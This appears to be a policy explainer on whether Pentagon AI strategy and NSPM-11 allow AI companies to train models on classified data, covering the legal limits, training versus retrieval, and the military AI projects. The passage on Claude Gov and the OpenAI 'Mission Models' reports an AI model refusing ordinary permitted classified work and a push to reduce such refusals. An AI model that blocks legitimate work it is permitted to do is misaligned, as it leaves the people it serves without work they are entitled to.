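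The Foreign Policy Research Institute supported the strategy but thought that enforcement would be the hardest part. Programme offices have their own reasons to hold on to data, and officials who approve software may not trust a colleague's review when they have to accept the risk themselves. If Hegseth can't overcome this resistance, the Institute expects a few excellent projects and little change elsewhere in the Department.

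## Do the strategy and later orders allow companies to train on secret data?

No order the government has published either directs the Department to let companies train models on classified data or forbids it. Hegseth's January orders cover access to data, and NSPM-11, Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, covers the AI that national security agencies should buy, adapt or build. Officials could draw on both to set up training on classified data, but they would also have to comply with older secrecy rules, some of which only Congress can change.

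### What did Hegseth order offices to do with their data?

Hegseth told the whole Department to comply with the "DoD Data Decrees". These are five rules from the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memo by Kathleen Hicks. She told offices to:

- share data as widely as possible, because all of it is a resource for the whole Department
- list their data in a linked catalogue
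- let other software read the data automatically
- store it so that it doesn't depend on one product
- protect it with access controls, encryption and monitoring.

Hicks wanted commanders and senior officials to work from the same figures, and she mentioned artificial intelligence only in the name of an office. Her rules would make it easier to assemble a training set, because data in a common format takes much less work to collect and clean, but they would help just as much with building a search tool or a budget chart. Offices must follow the rule on protecting data as strictly as the rule on sharing it.

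Hegseth wanted the catalogues to cover "all classification levels". He attributed this to Hicks's memo, which doesn't contain the phrase, although her "all DoD data" would naturally include secret data. A catalogue entry doesn't by itself give access to the data it describes. A CDAO engineer might learn from an entry that the Navy holds ten years of sonar recordings and which office controls them, but the recordings would stay where they are.

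He also told the under secretary for intelligence and security to give intelligence data "parallel treatment" and to establish "exploitation pathways" for it within 30 days. He did not define "pathways", which could mean a search tool for analysts, a copy of the data for programmers, or only a procedure for requesting access.

The CDAO's power to direct the release of "any DoW data" to "cleared users with valid purpose" goes further, because it lets a central office overrule the office that holds the data. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, who can settle the matter or refer it to Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary. Hegseth did not order automatic release if the seven days run out.

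He did put pressure on anyone inclined to refuse. In the text the Department of War published, he told officials to approach "equities" (agencies' interests in protecting their own information) "as if we were at war". He also wanted faster "cross-domain data access", which means moving data between networks with different classification levels. Engineers would probably need that to train one model on material from several networks.

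Hegseth was blunter three days later in Texas. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he called data hoarding "a national security risk" and said that the deputy secretary could reassign or dismiss staff, or withhold money, where barriers persisted, adding "within the statutory limits". An official could therefore lose her job for refusing a request that might be illegal to grant.

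### Does "AI exploitation" include training?

Hegseth did not define "AI exploitation". Intelligence staff use "exploitation" to mean getting useful information out of material they have collected, such as identifying the aircraft in a photograph. Training a model on such photographs is one way to make use of them, so the word is broad enough to cover training as well as search.

His speech points a little more towards training. "AI is only as good as the data that feeds it", he said, a line engineers often use about training data. But a chatbot that answers questions from retrieved reports also depends on the quality of those reports.

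The memo left the companies' role unclear, but in his speech at SpaceX Hegseth complained that data was invisible to "operators, engineers and industry who could help us exploit it". So he did include companies among those who should get the data, at least when addressing a company audience.

A speech has less authority than a signed order, though, and Hegseth promised only to make "all appropriate data" available, whereas the memo refers to "any DoW data". He also blamed "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes", meaning the separation between data held under federal law on the armed forces (Title 10) and data held under the law that covers most intelligence work (Title 50). Some of that separation comes from statutes, so he can't remove it himself.

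### Can a company engineer be a "cleared user"?

Company engineers can hold security clearances, as many defence contractors' staff do. If the Department hired a company to train a model, the company's cleared engineers would have a plausible "valid purpose" for seeing the data. Hegseth's wording does not limit "users" to soldiers and civil servants.

The Department's contracts already provide for sharing some information with AI companies. According to The Intercept, the July 2025 agreements approved all four AI companies to receive "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases" and briefings on military missions and threats. Benchmarks are for testing models, so engineers normally keep them out of training data. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026 allows its engineers to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

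One contract document comes closer to describing training. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document includes a task called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", which were to be designed for national security uses. OpenAI and the Pentagon called that document a draft. The February contract has the same heading, but the government blacked out everything under it. "Refinement" may well include fine-tuning, but the readable text doesn't mention classified training data.

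### What is the War Data Platform for?

On the day Hegseth signed the January memo, Feinberg reorganised Advana, a system that brings together data from across the Department for analysis. The Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026) splits it into three programmes. The first, the War Data Platform, is meant to give software a standard way to reach the Department's data. The second helps the Department prepare for financial audits, and the third moves Advana's other applications to the new platform.

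Feinberg wanted the platform to speed up the "development and integration of agentic AI and other applications". Developers usually build an AI agent by connecting a finished model to data and tools, which doesn't require changing its weights. He didn't mention training models or the classification of the data, so his memo supports retrieval better than the training plan.

The platform could still make training easier. An engineer who needs ten years of maintenance records could request them through one interface instead of negotiating with dozens of offices over file formats. But Feinberg gave priority to financial, purchasing, logistics and readiness data, because he wanted the Department to pass a full audit for fiscal 2028. Those records might help train a model to forecast shortages of spare parts, but they would be of little use for training one to interpret spy satellite images.

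### What did Trump order in NSPM-11?

Trump's memorandum has a wider reach than Hegseth's. It binds the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons, as well as the Department of War. It also replaces National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's policy on AI in national security. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump set out four "pillars":

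- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** Agencies must adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may use customised AI or build their own.
- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable and controllable, agencies must test it, and no company may be able to switch off or degrade a system that the forces depend on.
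- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for compliance.

Most of the remaining text assigns tasks. By 3 September 2026, 90 days after signing, officials were to update the policy on autonomous weapons, write rules for AI in national security systems, produce a plan for advanced computing and issue a classified annex. By 3 October, they were to speed up the purchase of new models from several vendors, start sharing data and models between agencies, and submit standard methods for testing AI. Trump also ordered an AI course for national security staff and a reserve of outside experts the government could call on.

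In the section on protecting AI companies' technology from theft, Trump told agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies and suggested that this could include help with vetting their personnel. A company also needs vetted staff before it can work with secret data, so the same help might shorten the wait for clearances.

#### The bar on disabling systems

The assurance pillar requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system or make major changes to it without government approval. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw or replace it overnight. It is harder to do this to a separate copy in a government-approved data centre, the arrangement O'Donnell's sources described for the training plan.

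Training would be a major change to the model. Trump allowed companies to make such changes only with the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is therefore compatible with classified training under government control, although Trump wrote it for a different purpose. Two former Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that the memo's provisions on working with companies grew out of the Anthropic dispute.

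#### Ending contracts

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. They can do this for default, meaning the company broke the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

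Using this clause against a company that declined to train on secret data would stretch its meaning. The pillars are instructions to agencies, and none requires a company to customise its model. Contracts could change that. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the government to turn the pillars into contract requirements. A company that had promised to adapt its model and then refused would be in a much weaker position.

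### Which parts of NSPM-11 support the training plan?

The permission for customised models comes closest to allowing companies to train on secret data. Trump wrote that agencies "may deploy commercially or internally customized AI technologies", and "commercially customized" presumably means customized by a company. Fine-tuning on an agency's own data is a standard way to customise a model, and an intelligence agency's data is largely secret. Hegseth's January memo contains no equivalent permission.

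The permission applies only where an ordinary commercial product "is not appropriate due to security or mission limitations", so an official would first have to explain why a finished model with access to the right documents wasn't good enough. Customising can also mean something much simpler than training, like giving a model standing instructions or connecting it to a database.

Trump also told the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of war and energy, and the head of the National Security Agency to create "joint AI data and model exchanges, accessible across multiple enclaves". An enclave is a separate secure network. The exchanges could let engineers in one agency train on another's data, or let one agency use another's model. They bring in secret data from agencies Hegseth does not command, which makes them more useful to the training plan than the CDAO's authority over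 the Department's own data. But Trump did not mention giving companies a role in the exchanges, and agencies could use them just to share documents and finished models.

The computing clause is harder to interpret. It calls for high-security AI facilities "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". *Harden It or Ship It?*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, reads this as a sign of future investment in infrastructure to "develop, evaluate, and deploy" models in classified settings, which would include training. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes facilities "to run future AI systems at scale". That points to inference, but similar chips can also handle training, so such a facility could host some fine-tuning even if that wasn't the plan.

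NSPM-11 can't explain how the training plan began, because Trump signed it almost three months after O'Donnell's article, but it could make the existing plan easier to defend.

### Which legal limits would still apply?

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a president's executive order, even though its power to waive "non-statutory requirements" would cover one if taken literally. A cabinet secretary can't set aside an order from the president, and Hegseth can't give the board a power he lacks. The same authority therefore can't change all of the main limits.

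| Rule | What it protects | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Nuclear weapon designs and related secrets | Congress |
| National Security Act of 1947 | Intelligence sources and methods | Congress |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Privacy Act | Americans' communications and personal records | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Information about Americans in intelligence files | The president |
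| Executive Order 13526 | Classified information in general | The president |
| 32 CFR Part 117 | Classified information that contractors hold | The Department, with the agreement of several other agencies |

#### Nuclear secrets and intelligence sources

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it classified. The Department of Energy oversees access to it, so the CDAO could not add warhead designs to a general training set just by ordering their release.

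The National Security Act requires the director of national intelligence to protect sources and methods from "unauthorized disclosure". The director can authorize access, so this requirement does not rule out training. But Hegseth could not order the CIA to hand over reports from its informants, because the agency is outside his Department.

#### The classification order

In Executive Order 13526, Obama required anyone given access to classified information to have official approval, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know. Under the order, a person has a need to know if they require "specific classified information" for a government task. That definition fits an analyst who asks for one report better than an engineer who asks for 50,000, because the engineer might need the whole collection without needing to know what is in any particular document.

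Obama also listed the people for whom an agency may waive need-to-know, including historians, former presidents and some former senior officials, but not software developers. An agency that shares a document can mark it to require permission before the recipient passes it on, which would give that agency a say over the document's use in a training set.

The order defines "access" as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, and this definition may cause the most trouble. If a trained model can reproduce parts of a document, anyone who can question the model arguably has access to that document. Lawyers would have to consider everyone who might use the model later, as well as the engineers who trained it.

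The Department is also trying to change how it decides what is secret. Feinberg's order of 5 October 2026 starts a trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the Department's original classification decisions. DefenseScoop reported that specially designated officials have historically made these decisions. Feinberg complained that wrong classifications trap "vital data in stovepipes". If less data were needlessly classified, companies could train on more of it without any exception to the rules.

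Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed that over-classification is a problem. But he warned that automation could produce mistakes faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separate items that each looked harmless. A training set could combine many such items. Obama's order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret.

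#### Rules for contractors

The regulation 32 CFR Part 117 governs companies that handle classified information. The government must approve the company, including any foreign ownership or influence, and clear the staff who will see the information. With rare exceptions, only US citizens can get clearances, which would exclude many engineers at AI companies. The company must also keep classified material on approved systems.

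These rules would probably apply to the trained weights as well as to the documents. Under Obama's order, someone who restates classified information in a new form must protect it as strictly as the original. Training on a document influences the weights, even though they don't restate it as a summary would, so a cautious security officer would presumably classify them at the level of the most sensitive data in the training set. The company could not then move the altered model to its commercial data centre.

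#### Data about Americans

American intelligence agencies mostly target foreigners, but they also hold Americans' names, messages and phone numbers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires procedures that limit how agencies keep and share any of this information they collect under that law. Executive Order 12333 requires similar rules, approved by the attorney general, for intelligence work more generally. The Privacy Act restricts how the government discloses its personal records on citizens and permanent residents.

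Some of these rules require agencies to delete information after a set time. Deleting an intercepted email from a database doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so lawyers would have to decide whether the agency was still "keeping" the email. The safest course would be to remove Americans' data before training, but that is slow and imperfect in an archive of millions of messages.

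Trump's accountability pillar adds little to these protections, because it mostly forbids surveillance that was already unlawful. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Trump also specified that the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an American who objected to the use of her data would have to rely on the older laws.

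### How strong is the claim to authority?

Supporters of the training plan don't need an order that names it. Contractors have built weapons and intelligence systems with classified information for decades, without a secretary's separate permission for every technique. Hegseth ordered officials to open their data to AI and complained that industry couldn't see it. Trump then allowed agencies to use models that companies had customised. Together, Hegseth and Trump approved most of what the plan requires.

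But neither man combined those pieces, and the most useful clauses come with conditions such as "consistent with security guidelines" and "consistent with applicable law". Both men wrote mainly about getting finished models to users quickly. The January data orders also concern access, which is much easier to reverse than training, so they are a poor basis for claiming permission to train on secret data.

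The classified annexes to the January memo and NSPM-11 might settle the matter, but the public can't see them.

The published texts give the Department enough authority for a narrow trial. It could hire cleared engineers to fine-tune a model on its own satellite images, all with the same classification, and limit access to analysts already allowed to see those images. Training a model on several agencies' secrets and opening it to the whole Department would require those agencies' consent, and every user might need to be authorized to see all the training data.

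## What would training add to letting a model read secret documents?

A narrow trial on satellite images would be worthwhile only if training taught a model something it couldn't learn by reading. With retrieval, a model can already look up last month's report on an airfield. Training might teach it a skill that analysts struggle to describe in a report, such as telling a missile launcher from a fuel truck in a radar image.

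### How could a company train a model in a closed facility?

O'Donnell's sources described the arrangement only in outline, and the Department has published no procedure, but a project to teach a model to read radar images would probably go like this:

1. The company delivers a copy of the model's weights and the training software. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Security staff check the files before anyone loads them onto the closed system.
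2. Cleared analysts choose images and label them with the right answers. They set some aside for testing.
3. Engineers train the model on the rest and save the new weights.
4. They test it on the images set aside, which should come from other places and dates, because a second picture of the same airfield would be too easy. They also repeat older tests to check whether the model has got worse at other work.
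5. An official decides whether to approve the model for use.
6. Staff connect the approved model to the analysts' software and restrict who can use it.
7. The new weights stay on classified systems.

Labelling could take the longest. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud, but the pictures are hard for an untrained person to read. In *SARLANG-1M*, Wei, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assembled 118,331 radar images with more than a million labels. Where they had an ordinary photograph of the same scene, they used AI models to describe it and attached the description to the radar image. Reviewers then removed mistakes, including mentions of colour, which radar doesn't record.

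Text needs preparation too. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military AI models, turned documents into 1.6 million training records. One model summarised each document, a second wrote questions and answers about it, and a third approved, corrected or rejected them. If the documents were secret, all three models would also have to run inside the facility.

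Retraining an approved model could also mean repeating some of its security tests, which took months for ChatGPT even for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

### Which methods teach facts, and which teach skills?

Engineers can combine several methods, and each needs different material.

| Method | What engineers supply | What it does best | Main weakness |
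|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A searchable store of documents | Provides current facts and a source to check | Little help if no document explains what to look for |
| Continued pretraining | Large amounts of unlabelled text or images | Teaches a field's vocabulary and background | Doesn't by itself make a model good at answering questions |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples with correct answers | Teaches a defined task, such as naming vehicles | Teaches the labellers' mistakes too |
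| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and a way to score answers | Improves work that is easier to check than to demonstrate | Can't reward an answer the model never tries |

In continued pretraining, the model practises predicting the next piece of text in new documents, as it did in its original training. In reinforcement learning, it tries several answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. An intelligence agency could base some scores on later events. For example, a model might estimate from an image whether a ship is preparing to leave port, and the next day's image would show whether it had left.

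Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, measured what successive stages of training add. The team, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, trained an open model of 8 billion weights using only public material, mostly American military manuals and news. Before this training, the model answered 72.0% of 973 multiple-choice questions correctly. Continued pretraining on the manuals raised this to 78.5%, and supervised fine-tuning, which included 255,000 military questions and answers, raised it to 85.1%. A last stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, added about one more point. Fine-tuning without the continued pretraining reached only 80.3%, nearly five points less than with it.

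The training also weakened some of the model's general abilities. The average score on the five general tests that every version took fell from 64.0 to 61.1 after fine-tuning, then recovered to 63.4 after the last stage. The finished model was about five points worse at following precise instructions than the standard chat version of the same open model. Park and colleagues mixed ordinary training material in with the military text, a common way to keep a model from losing earlier abilities, and the losses might have been larger without it.

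### How can a small update change a large model?

A model's weights sit in large rectangular grids of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation, usually known as LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which the engineers train:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. At rank 16, B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying them gives a grid the same size as W, so every number in W can change. But the engineers train only

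(8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

numbers, or about 0.39% of the original. (Many versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.) The rank limits how varied the change can be, because every column of BA is a mixture of the same 16 columns of B. That is often enough when a task mostly requires the model to redirect abilities it already has.

Engineers can store B and A, together called an adapter, in a separate file. A facility could therefore keep one adapter for each collection of secrets and load only those that an analyst is cleared to use. Each adapter could hold only a limited amount of information. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that adapters of higher rank retain more, but that at any fixed rank recall gets worse as engineers add items.

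An adapter is small compared with the model, but it can still hold a lot of secrets. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by storing them. The adapters held between 2 and 3.4 bits for each number trained. At 2 bits, the 262,144 numbers in the example could hold about 524,000 bits. Recording a position anywhere on Earth to within about ten metres takes roughly 43 bits, so the update to this one matrix could in principle store some 12,000 secret locations, and an adapter usually changes many matrices. These figures are a ceiling, though, since Tan and colleagues used small models and trained the adapters to memorise as much as possible.

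In a second experiment, they trained the same adapter on an ordinary task, with secret numbers planted in some of the answers. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the exact wording of each answer, including the secret. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model itself produces, and the model rarely or never produced the secret. This suggests reinforcement learning could be a safer way to teach a skill from classified material, if the result holds for much larger models and harder tasks.

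### Does training beat retrieval in tests?

There is no known public measurement of a frontier model trained on classified data. The available studies are proxies that use medical questions, public military documents and civilian radar images, mostly with models far smaller than those the Pentagon buys.

The cleanest comparisons come from medicine, because Google publishes both a general model, Gemma, and a version adapted to medicine, MedGemma. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested small versions of both, with 4 billion weights, on the same 1,273 medical exam questions, with and without retrieved passages. Gemma scored 46.4% alone and 47.3% with retrieval, a difference small enough to be chance. Training helped clearly more, as MedGemma scored 53.3% alone and 51.4% with retrieval.

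Larger versions of the two models, with 27 billion weights, gave the opposite result on a different task. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical reviews, each of which combines the results of many studies. Other AI models marked the conclusions from 0 to 5, and their marks agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. Gemma scored 1.77 from memory and MedGemma scored 2.17. With summaries of the right studies, Gemma scored 2.58 and MedGemma 2.72. Retrieval raised Gemma's score about twice as much as medical training did, and it cut MedGemma's lead from 0.40 to 0.14.

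Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An exam question usually describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, so the hard part is the reasoning. Buskila suggests that a model this small may also struggle to use three extra passages. A review's conclusion depends on what particular studies found, and a model can hardly work that out without reading them. Much intelligence work is like the review, because answering a question about yesterday's troop movements requires yesterday's reports, but recognising a vehicle in a blurred image is more like the diagnosis.

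Ha and colleagues also reversed the factual claims in the studies to test whether the models would detect the change. None did, and MedGemma's score fell to 1.00, so its medical training did not protect it from false evidence. A military model that relies on its documents in the same way could repeat a false report planted by an enemy, whether or not it had trained on secret data.

#### Military documents

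EdgeRunner AI's results look the most favourable to training. The company fine-tuned an open model of 20 billion weights and compared it with GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's best models, on four military tests at three levels of reasoning effort. The smaller model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven. On general tests, it did significantly worse than the original open model in only one of 18 comparisons, which was on school mathematics at the lowest effort. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French study, likewise reports that an open model adapted to defence gained specialist knowledge without losing general ability.

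A tie in these tests doesn't mean two models are equally good. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations, but with only 142 questions the difference could have been chance. On the largest test, of 5,000 questions, it made about 5% fewer errors at the same setting, which was unlikely to be chance. EdgeRunner sells the model and keeps the questions hidden, citing national security, although American military staff can ask to audit them. It also used a version of its training-data process to help write three of the four tests, so its model may have had practice with that style of question.

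In the South Korean test, GPT-5 answered 92.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without any special training, compared with 86.0% for the finished military model. It also did better on written answers. GPT-5 had helped to filter the questions, which may have favoured it. Still, the military model beat a general model from the same family that was almost four times its size, so training made up for a large difference in size.

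#### Radar images

Training made the biggest difference on radar images. Wei and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion weights on questions such as which objects an image contains, how many there are and where. Fine-tuning with a small adapter (rank 8) raised its accuracy from 38.6% to 73.3%. Three other models improved by 37 to 40 points. *SARChat-Bench-2M* (2025) also reports that 16 models that were good with ordinary pictures struggled with radar images until they were trained on them.

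Some of the gain may have come from learning to give the short answers the test required, since many questions followed templates. Wei and colleagues described the tuned models as comparable to human experts, but that comparison used only 30 questions and three experts. The best model got 19 right, and the experts averaged about 17. The experiments covered only radar tasks, so they don't show whether the models became worse at reading ordinary photographs. They do show that training can teach a model to read radar, but the untuned models used for comparison had no retrieval, so we don't know how much a good set of reference images would have helped.

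### What do Claude Gov and earlier military models show?

Companies have already made special models for classified work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a set that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Anthropic said these models refused less often when handling classified material and were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents, using important languages and dialects, and interpreting cybersecurity data.

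Claude Gov shows that a company can adapt a frontier model for secret work and install it where only cleared people can use it. It does not show that training on secrets helps, because Anthropic published no test scores with the announcement and did not say it had used classified training data. The company said it had built the models from customers' feedback. If an agency had reported, for instance, that Claude kept refusing to summarise documents with a secret marking, Anthropic's engineers could have written harmless documents with similar markings and trained the model to summarise them, without seeing a secret.

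The disputed OpenAI contract document also addressed refusals, saying the company's "Mission Models" were to "have minimal refusal rates", The Intercept reported. OpenAI said it had rejected that wording, and the Pentagon said no active contract with the company contains it. The document is evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that behaves differently, which is separate from wanting one that has learned from secret files.

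The Pentagon has developed image recognition under Project Maven since 2017, which is a precedent for training on the armed forces' own data. Maven is a better guide to preparing classified data than to how a chatbot trained on it would behave. Both kinds of training require laborious labelling, but a program that identifies trucks in images can give only a limited range of answers. An analyst can ask a language model almost anything, so it is harder to test and could reveal its training data in many more ways.

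### Would a stronger general model do just as well?

Even if training works, it may not be worth the effort. In the medical review test, Google's general model Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 from memory alone, which was better than MedGemma scored when given all the right studies. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Remote Sensing Image Understanding* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that general models also matched or beat specialised ones on several tasks involving satellite and aerial images, although the specialised models did well at locating objects from a description and answering questions about very detailed images. Researchers had built the specialised models partly because early general models were poor at counting objects and spotting changes between images.

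Specialised models can also become outdated quickly. Emil Michael said that the leading company changes "every month" and perhaps every week, as Vincent reported. An adapter generally works only with the model it was trained on. The labelled data would still be useful, but engineers would have to repeat the training, testing and approval each time the Department changed models.

Simpler improvements may matter more in the meantime. One official told Vincent that he or she could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't work inside an email inbox or let staff build agents. This was one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil was an unclassified system, but training on secret data would not add either feature.

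The best reply to the sceptic is that general models improve by learning from data their developers can get, and some military data is not available to them. *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 115 models by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, found that language models built specially for radar were not significantly better than models trained on a mixture of satellite data. The researchers attributed this largely to a shortage of good, labelled radar images that are publicly available. Military archives could hold the missing images. The finding also partly supports the sceptic, because it suggests that a model may need some radar training without having to specialise in radar.

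The labels may be more useful for training than the images. Companies sell radar images, but a customer who buys one of an airfield won't learn from it that two of the six launchers were decoys. An intelligence agency might know this from an informant or a later inspection. Training on thousands of such cases could teach a model to notice differences that experienced analysts recognise but have never written down. Retrieval could give a general model a few similar cases, which may be all that exist for a rare weapon, but where there are thousands, training can use all of them.

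Most of the published comparisons are also between a small trained model and a large untrained one, while the Pentagon plans to train versions of the companies' own models. A useful test would give a frontier model and a trained copy of it the same retrieval system, then compare them on cases neither had seen. The Pentagon could run that test in its reported first trial on unclassified data, before training any model on classified data.

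## Which of the strategy's aims would classified training serve, and which would it hinder?

Two months after O'Donnell's article, a named official described part of the idea on the record. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May about plans for an "AI Arsenal" of government data centres. The largest would draw at least 100 megawatts each and allow the Department to "train the largest, most complex foundational AI models on national scale classified datasets". The Department would use smaller regional centres to fine-tune models for particular parts of the world, for example to recognise military equipment in the Indo-Pacific or understand dialects in communications intercepted in the Middle East.

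Stanley, who runs the CDAO, did not say whether AI companies would do this training, so his statement confirms only part of what O'Donnell reported. Both of his examples are recognition tasks, the kind of task that the radar experiments suggest training helps most.

He did not connect the data centres to the seven Pace-Setting Projects, and the Department has not published which secret data each project would use. Aalok Mehta of CSIS cautioned that outsiders can't know which military tasks need such data. Any match between secret data and a project is therefore an educated guess based on the project's stated purpose.

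### The warfighting projects

Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with AI, so far mainly with groups of drones that coordinate themselves. In January 2026, troops in Florida sent four drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. The CDAO then invited companies to compete in quarterly trials called Crucibles. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) reports that the office wanted drones from several makers to find and attack targets together with very little help from an operator, even when an enemy jams their navigation.

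The CDAO also asked for software that recognises many types of target and for "in-field learning" that can adjust the software's confidence thresholds during a mission. A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the software reports a match. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 requires no change to the model's weights, and would reduce false alarms but make the software miss more real targets.

For Swarm Forge, the classified data would probably be pictures and heat signatures of enemy vehicles. Stanley mentioned analysing combat footage to identify enemy equipment and coordinate swarms. Training probably matters more than retrieval, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't search a database at headquarters. But the drone would presumably carry a small recognition program, while the plan O'Donnell reported concerned large language models. Swarm Forge is therefore a good argument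 for training on classified data in general, but a weaker one for that plan.

Agent Network gives commanders AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the suppliers as Palantir, whose software Maven is built on, and Lumbra, a newer company that coordinates AI agents. The Department stressed that the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves.

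The CDAO plans to embed the agents in systems like Maven, which runs on secret and top secret networks and in special access programmes, as AFCEA reported. The agents will therefore presumably handle some of the Department's most sensitive data. But much of that data will be about what is happening now, so retrieval matters most here. Training might teach an agent to write orders in the correct military format, but engineers could probably teach that with unclassified examples.

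Stanley's account of Maven also suggests that connecting systems matters more than training. He said that "the world's best computer vision models mean nothing inside a broken workflow", and recalled analysts moving between eight unconnected screens.

Ender's Foundry builds simulations for trying out tactics. DARPA says its two-year DISCORD programme implements the project. DARPA wants software that turns live sensor data and detailed simulations into varied tactical options that commanders can check for themselves. The work it advertised is controlled unclassified information. In *All Players*, a separate notice seeking simulation software, DIU admits that the Department can't rehearse its war plans at the scale and speed that modern war requires. It isn't clear whether that software is part of Ender's Foundry, but simulating a real war plan would presumably require secret facts, such as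 the range of an enemy missile.

Engineers can enter classified facts into a simulator without training a language model on them. An AI system could then train in the simulator through reinforcement learning. It might fight the same battle a million times, with the simulator scoring the results, and learn which moves tend to win. The system would never read a secret document, but its tactics would still depend on the secrets in the simulator. If it always kept its ships 310 kilometres from a certain coast, a careful observer could guess the range of the missiles there.

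### The intelligence projects

Open Arsenal is supposed to speed up the use of technical intelligence, meaning information about how foreign weapons work. In the Department of War memo, Hegseth wrote of "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Breaking Defense suggested this may refer to rapidly updating weapons' software and "mission data files", which a fighter's warning system can use, for example, to match radar signals to threats.

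If that guess is right, the project would use recordings of foreign radars and reports on captured equipment. Training on thousands of recorded signals could help a model recognise a familiar radar after the enemy has altered its signal slightly. But "hours" leaves almost no time to retrain, test and approve a model for a wholly new radar. An engineer could add the new signal to a data file much sooner, so training would have to happen in advance, on the archive, and a simpler method like this would have to handle the emergency.

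Project Grant is the hardest to assess. Hegseth said only that it would transform deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Breaking Defense called this the most mysterious of the seven project descriptions. Four months later Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, used almost the same words in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Stanley added that Indo-Pacific Command helps lead the project and that, like Open Arsenal, it would remove barriers between military (Title 10) and intelligence (Title 50) data.

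The strategy could plausibly be read as calling for software that estimates how a rival will respond to a naval patrol or an exercise, then compares the estimate with what happens. The software would draw on secret reports about how the rival's leaders reacted to earlier moves. But there may be only a few dozen comparable crises, which is very little data for training a model to predict the next one. Retrieval would at least let an analyst read the earlier cases and judge how similar they are, which would suit Hegseth's demand for "interpretable results".

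### The office projects

Hegseth wants GenAI.mil to bring leading models to all three million personnel "at all classification levels". Stanley told the House subcommittee that the secret and top secret versions need "more bespoke engineering" than the unclassified one, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. The immediate job is therefore to get already trained models running on the secret and top secret networks.

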